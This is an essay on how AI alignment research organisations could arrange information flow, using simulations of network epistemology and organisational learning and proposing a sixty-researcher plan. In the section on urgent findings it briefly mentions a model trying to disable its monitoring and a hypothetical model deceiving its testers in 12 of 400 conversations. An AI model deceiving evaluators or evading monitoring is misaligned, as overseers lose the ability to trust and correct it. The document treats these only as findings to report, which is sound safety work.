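A community that has not agreed by its deadline still has to act. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) simulated learning on a network built from records of real contacts between people, so its links changed over time. Agreement took longer on this network than on static ones. The simulated communities agreed on the wrong answer only on the complete network, and only occasionally, on harder problems. But they reached the right answer less often on the changing network than on most of the static ones, presumably because many runs on it ended without agreement.

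Failing to agree is not as bad as agreeing on the wrong approach if the community has a sensible way to choose, such as going with the majority or following the approach with the best evidence so far. Suppose a group of ten that failed to agree would still choose correctly 75 per cent of the time. To match the complete network, the cycle would then need only a 64 per cent chance of agreeing in time, instead of 92 per cent. This makes a good fallback almost as important as the choice of network.

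An undecided community also knows that it is uncertain, so it can keep extra safeguards in place and watch for signs that it has chosen badly. A community that agreed too early may see no reason to do either. A hesitant choice may therefore do less harm than a confident one that is equally likely to be wrong.

Agreeing too late has different drawbacks. Users wait longer for any benefits the system would bring, and a less careful developer may build it first. In that case, a correct conclusion may still influence later systems, but it comes too late to influence the first one, which mattered most.

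### Choices that can be undone

How long to wait depends on how bad a mistake would be. In a group of ten, sharing everything raises the chance of agreeing on the wrong approach from about 3 to about 11 per cent. That extra risk is worth taking if the delay it avoids would do more than 8 per cent as much harm as a mistake. A reversible mistake that wastes six months therefore justifies a delay of only about two weeks, while a mistake as bad as losing 50 years justifies a delay of four years.

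Replacing one monitoring program with another is usually easy to undo, so a developer can adopt a promising one quickly. Publishing a model's weights is much harder to undo, because other people will keep copies. Letting a model build its successor may fall between these cases if developers can return to an older model, but any fault the successor inherits could be hard to find. Mowshowitz calls the time after which human decisions can no longer, in practice, change what happens the "Point of No Return". He considers it realistic, though unlikely, that humanity will pass it in 2027.

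Reversing a choice also requires somebody to discover the mistake, so quick adoption is safe only if researchers keep testing the alternatives.

When a choice is irreversible, that is a reason to prefer a slower, more accurate network only if the community has time to wait. If the deadline is fixed, a network that would find the right answer a year too late gives no protection against a mistake, however terrible the mistake would be.

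### Slowing development on purpose

Developers can also try to extend the deadline. Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that on 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed slower development. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic is using the time to strengthen safeguards and has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to areas such as safety and monitoring.

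Six weeks allows six weekly rounds or 42 daily ones. Forty-two rounds is about twice what the complete network of 100 needs on average, but makes almost no difference to the cycle. According to the article's Chinese version, *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, Amodei has also proposed requiring developers to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors, with limited exceptions for safety work.

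The exceptions matter because a pause gives alignment researchers extra rounds only if their own work continues. Halting all research for 90 days would postpone the deadline by 90 days but give them no extra rounds. If they need the new model for their experiments, delaying its training could slow them down.

OpenAI has proposed that developers prove they have reliable safeguards for each level of capability before moving to it. Unlike a pause of fixed length, this would give researchers as long as they needed to produce the evidence. But a company that could not proceed until its researchers agreed would have a reason to press them to agree early.

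Competition limits how long one country can wait. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months, or about 28 weekly rounds, behind American ones. It argues that an American slowdown would probably use up only part of this lead, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

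## Arranging information flow inside one research organisation

Even if a slowdown gives alignment researchers more time, their organisation still decides who hears which results and when. Management researchers have modelled this decision since 1991. Their models describe members of a single firm, so they fit a unified AI project more closely than models of a whole scientific field do.

### Learning from the official view

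March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated a firm whose members learn from its official beliefs, which March calls the organisational code. The code also gradually changes to match what the best-informed members think. In an AI laboratory, the code might include the leadership's ranking of alignment approaches, the usual training recipe and the standard tests.

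The simulated world consists of 30 yes-or-no facts. On each fact, each of the firm's 50 members is randomly assigned a correct belief, a wrong belief or no opinion, while the code starts with no beliefs. In each period, members have a fixed chance of adopting each of the code's beliefs that differs from their own. The code then learns from the members whose beliefs are correct on more facts than the code's. On any fact, the chance that it switches to their majority view is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the code's learning rate and k is the number of these members who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. If p is 0.5 and k is 3, the chance is 87.5 per cent. Nobody observes the facts directly, so knowledge improves only through copying.

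The members and the code always ended up agreeing, though often on some false beliefs. Their beliefs were most accurate when the code learned quickly from members who learned slowly from it. Members who adopt the code's beliefs at once usually become more accurate, but the code can then learn nothing from them. Suppose the code is wrong about a fact and one member is right. If she adopts its beliefs with a probability of 0.9 per period, she has a 0.1 per cent chance of still being right after three periods. Lowering the probability to 0.1 raises that chance to 73 per cent, which gives the code time to learn from her.

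In March's model, a firm with a mixture of fast and slow learners ended up knowing more than a firm whose members all learned at the mixture's average rate. The slow learners contributed more than their share of the improvement, while the fast learners got most of the early benefit. March saw no obvious reason for anyone to learn slowly when everyone else learns fast, so slow learning has the same free-rider problem as exploration.

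Newcomers can provide variety too. In firms whose members learned fast, moderate staff turnover improved the code. New recruits knew less than the people they replaced, but what they knew was less likely to be in the code already. March notes that this benefit would shrink if the firm hired people who already shared its views.

Turnover mattered even more when the facts could change. March gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, a firm stopped learning about these changes once everyone agreed, and its knowledge eventually became no better than guessing. At that rate of change, fixed beliefs lose half their advantage over guessing about every 17 periods. A firm that replaced about 10 per cent of its members each period kept a moderate level of knowledge. An AI developer faces a similar danger if each new generation of models makes some of its agreed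 beliefs about alignment outdated.

March also compares independent projects with a single coordinated one. The coordinated project will probably do better on average, but the results of independent projects vary more, so the best of them may beat it. If the quality of six teams' results follows a normal distribution, the best will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Even if each team's expected result were a full standard deviation worse than the coordinated project's, the best of the six would usually be competitive with it. This helps an organisation only if it can tell which result is best, and it may not be able to when alignment tests are unreliable.

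### Teams with a few links between them

In March's model, the members of a firm learn from each other only through the code. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006) have them learn directly from their contacts instead. Each person has 100 beliefs, divided into blocks of five, and earns five points for a block only if all five beliefs are right. People work in teams of seven. In each period, each person looks at the contacts with higher scores and, for each belief, adopts the majority view among them with a probability of 0.3.

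Fang and her colleagues then replaced some of the links inside teams with random links to other teams. The final average score was highest when about 10 per cent of links crossed between teams, which gives a team of seven about four outside contacts, and it fell as that share rose further. The average was 36.7 out of 100 when everyone was linked to everyone else, and close to zero when the teams had no contact.

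Isolated teams did so badly partly because they started with few correct answers and could not learn more from other teams. A random block has a 1 in 243 chance of being completely right, so a team of seven starts with, on average, about 0.6 of the 20 blocks correct. Across an organisation of 280 people, somebody starts with the right answer to about 14 of the blocks. (The paper's text gives 280 as the number of people, but its appendix gives 1,000, in which case somebody has the right answer to nearly all of them.) In the complete network, everyone can learn from everyone else, but their solutions become alike so quickly that most of the correct blocks are lost before anyone has combined them.

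The published version of the study, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design* (2010), also found that a moderate number of links between teams was best. But a laboratory should not treat 10 per cent as a target, because the people in the simulation always know exactly who is doing better and never think of anything new, so variety they lose cannot return.

An organisation can also separate its teams temporarily. In *Temporarily Divide to Conquer* (2003), Siggelkow and Levinthal simulated firms that had to find a new way of working after their environment changed. One firm made all its decisions centrally, another split them permanently between two divisions, and a third started with two divisions and later reunited them. When a firm's activities strongly affected each other, the reunited firm did best in the long run. Its divisions had explored combinations that a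 central manager would have rejected, and reuniting them let the firm resolve the conflicts between their choices.

The right structure also depends on how fast conditions change. Siggelkow and Rivkin's *Speed and Search* (2005) distinguishes turbulent environments, in which firms must improve quickly, from complex ones, in which they must search broadly. Alignment researchers probably face both, since new models appear every few months and alignment methods interact in ways nobody fully understands. A structure that suits only one condition could serve them badly.

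### Which measures are practical and ethical?

Some causes of diversity in the models would make poor policies. Few scientists would choose to be stubborn or biased, and ignoring some colleagues' work is unfair to them even if it helps the group. Philosophers of science who have reviewed the network models therefore distinguish measures a community could adopt from faults that happen to help.

They also argue against restricting communication among scientists. To do so, professional societies would have to hold fewer conferences or journals would have to publish more slowly, and scientists would still want to tell each other what they had found. Restrictions would also risk wasted time and lasting disagreement, and they would violate the norm that academic scientists share their results.

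They would rather have funders coordinate research by giving most of their money to the most promising theories and reserving smaller amounts for the rest, with larger reserves when accuracy matters more than speed. Laboratories with specialised equipment cannot easily change topics, so funders might give long-term grants to those already working on less popular topics. Researchers on these topics are less likely to make a discovery, so it would be fair to compensate them for the risk. When experts disagree about which projects are promising, a weighted lottery can give every acceptable project a chance while favouring those that reviewers prefer.

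This kind of coordination is difficult in academic science, where researchers choose their own topics and money comes from many sources. The director of a single organisation can easily create a protected budget, but she can cancel it just as easily when she loses faith in the approach, so she would need to commit in advance to keeping it.

An approach may deserve some support even after fair tests show that it is worse. For example, a drug that works less well than its rival might work extremely well when combined with another treatment, but nobody will discover this if everyone stops studying it. Doctors may have ethical reasons to stop using such a drug, but alignment researchers can usually test an unpopular method on a small model that nobody outside the laboratory uses.

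The same philosophers do support separating groups temporarily to check a result. In the Event Horizon Telescope project, four teams worked in isolation, using different methods to produce images of a black hole, and then compared the images. Their similarity was stronger evidence that they were accurate because no team could have copied another's mistake. Such separation keeps tests of the same question independent. A protected budget has a different purpose, which is to preserve rival answers.

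### Keeping a minority together

A protected budget allows a minority to go on working, but its members still have to persuade their colleagues. Heydari Fard (2025), in *Challenging the Consensus*, simulated a community of 40 people, 80 per cent of whom had settled on a solution with a score of 0.290. The remaining eight shared a better solution, with a score of 0.619. Everyone had four neighbours, and would copy a neighbour's solution if it seemed better than their own. People gave equal weight to a solution's score and to its popularity:

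apparent value = 0.5 × score + 0.5 × share of neighbours who use it

If the eight who hold the better solution are scattered, a typical member has no neighbours who share it, so it seems to be worth only 0.31 to her. Each of her neighbours has three neighbours who share the majority's solution, so that solution seems to be worth 0.52 to them. She therefore abandons the better solution for theirs. If the eight are together, a member at the edge of the group may have three neighbours who share her solution. It then seems to be worth 0.68 to her, and a neighbour outside the group who values the majority's solution at 0.52 has reason to switch to hers.

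When a minority with the better solution was kept together, the whole community adopted that solution in 88 per cent of runs, compared with 25 per cent when the minority was scattered. Keeping the minority together also slowed agreement. It did not help a minority with a worse solution convert the majority.

Grouping the minority together helped mainly when there was pressure to conform. Without that pressure, the better solution had a reasonable chance of spreading even from a scattered minority. Grouping also helped only if the minority agreed among themselves from the start, and it made almost no difference while the majority was still exploring. A manager might therefore leave sceptics spread across teams at first, but bring them together once most of the organisation has settled on a favourite approach.

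In this model, people know the true score of every solution they see. But in a laboratory with a flawed test, a close-knit minority might persuade everyone to adopt an approach that only appears better.

### Comparing the options

An organisation can combine several of these measures, each of which has its own cost and its own way of failing.

| Measure | Evidence for it | Main cost | Sign of failure |
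|---|---|---|---|
| Independent first phase | *Temporarily Divide to Conquer*; AI agents had more varied ideas when they wrote before talking | Teams duplicate work and repeat each other's mistakes | Teams produce nearly identical plans without having talked |
| Subgroups with a few links | Fang and colleagues' simulations | Good ideas spread slowly | Teams remain unaware of solutions that others have already found |
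| Scheduled sharing | Groups in intermittent contact found the best route often and had good average routes | Useful results arrive late | News leaks early, or teams rush weak results to meet the date |
| Protected budget | Kummerfeld and Zollman's model; Nakajima's coordinator | Some people work on an approach that really is worse | Managers borrow the team's staff or computing power for other work |
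| Separate evaluation team | Claims confirmed by more independent groups replicated more often | Evaluators need time, access and expertise | Evaluators rely on the developers' own tests |
| Different base models for AI agents | Copies of one model nearly all began a search at the same point | Some agents are less capable, and the software is harder to maintain | Different models propose the same methods and miss the same faults |

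The case for subgroups rests mainly on simulations. An experiment supports intermittent contact, but its groups had only three people each. The evidence for using different base models is indirect, but an organisation can test whether two models differ by planting faults in a piece of research and asking agents built on each model to find them. If both miss mostly the same faults, the second model adds almost nothing.

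A protected budget and a separate evaluation team are the best measures to start with, because neither requires anyone to withhold information. An independent first phase is also fairly safe, since it ends on a fixed date. Long-lasting barriers between teams carry more risk. Adopting every measure at full strength could prevent agreement. In Zollman's simulations, the combination of firm opinions and sparse links prevented it within the time he allowed.

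AI developers have published little about how results pass between their own alignment teams, and none appears to have described a protected budget for approaches its leaders doubt. The two closest examples come from Anthropic. One is the experiment in which Wen and colleagues gave each automated researcher its own direction, and the other is the plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Neither shows how Anthropic organises its human researchers.

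### What colleagues need to know at once

Any rule that delays sharing should exempt safety-critical findings, such as a model's attempt to disable its monitoring, a security hole, contaminated training data, or a fault in a test that several teams use. Suppose one team of ten in a laboratory of 60 researchers finds such a fault in a shared test and waits 12 weeks to tell the others. The other 50 researchers may spend a total of 600 working weeks relying on a broken test.

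A researcher can usually carry on with her experiments without knowing that another team is ahead or that a manager thinks her approach has failed. Hearing this early may lead her to drop the approach before she has tested it properly. But anyone deciding whether to release a model needs to hear such judgements immediately.

Some findings contain both kinds of information. Suppose a model trained with a new method deceives its testers in 12 of 400 conversations. Everyone should learn of the deception, and of the circumstances that produced it, on the same day. The team can wait until the next scheduled exchange to debate whether the method has failed.

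Managers could misuse these rules to hide bad news. To prevent this, any researcher should be free to report a safety problem to everyone without asking permission, and should treat doubtful cases as urgent.

Researchers can all turn against an approach because of the results alone, as they did in Zollman's medical example, so withholding verdicts is not enough to prevent premature agreement. An organisation that shares its data promptly still needs to assign somebody to the approach that currently looks worse.

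### An illustration: sixty researchers for a year

The following plan illustrates how these measures could fit together. Nobody has tested it, and its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Sixty researchers work in six teams of ten. Four teams develop the four approaches that the leadership considers most promising. The fifth team develops an approach chosen by weighted lottery from the rest, and keeps its staff and computing power for the whole year whatever its results. The sixth team works only on testing the other five teams' models. It designs its own tests and runs them using AI agents built on a different base model from theirs.

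For the first three months, the teams exchange only urgent findings. From the fourth month, each researcher also has one contact in another team. The organisation then has 270 links within teams and 30 between them, so 10 per cent of the links are between teams, as in the best-performing simulations by Fang and colleagues.

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous behaviour, security problems, and faults in shared tests, data or code | Everyone | The same day |
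| All test results | The evaluation team and anyone deciding on a release | As they arrive |
| Methods and practical problems | Contacts in other teams | At any time from month 4 |
| Full results, including failures | Everyone | At the end of months 3, 6, 9 and 12 |
| Rankings and verdicts | Everyone | At the same quarterly meetings, after discussion of the results |

Before each quarterly meeting ends, the researchers write down their own rankings of the approaches. The leaders announce theirs only after that, so that nobody can copy them.

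The leadership may drop one of its four favoured approaches only after two bad quarters in a row. A quarter is bad if the approach misses a target fixed at the start of the year on both its own team's tests and the evaluation team's. The table compares this rule with two others, assuming that a good approach has a 20 per cent chance of a bad quarter, a poor one has an 80 per cent chance, and one quarter's result does not affect the next.

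| Rule for ending a line of work | Chance of ending a good approach within the year | Chance of ending a poor approach within the year |
|---|---|---|
| One bad quarter | 59% | 99.8% |
| Two bad quarters in a row | 10% | 90% |
| Three bad quarters in a row | 1% | 61% |

Waiting for a second bad quarter greatly reduces the risk of dropping a good approach because of bad luck, and still ends most of the poor ones. It doesn't protect against a test that is wrong in the same way every time, so the approach must also fail the evaluation team's tests. If a safety problem made the work itself dangerous, the organisation would immediately suspend all work on the approach, including the protected team's.

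When a line of work ends, its team stores the models, code and data so that others can resume it later. Most of the team then joins the remaining teams, so the organisation gradually concentrates on the surviving approaches. At the end of the year, a new lottery gives the protected place to a neglected approach, and approaches that the leadership has ended are eligible.

The plan's most visible drawback is that it commits ten of the sixty researchers to the protected team. If that team's work proves useless and its members could have been equally productive elsewhere, the rest of the organisation's work takes 20 per cent longer than it would have with all sixty. The plan also depends on ten people being enough to make progress on an approach, which may not be true for research on the largest models. If the leadership had to choose an approach within six months, the teams would need to meet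 about every six weeks to have the same number of exchanges.

The organisation can use the researchers' written rankings to check the plan. If the rankings are almost identical after the first three months, separating the teams has produced little independent judgement, and the organisation may need people or AI models with different assumptions. If the rankings still differ as much as they did at the start after a year of seeing the same results, the teams probably need more contact with each other, or a test that they all accept.
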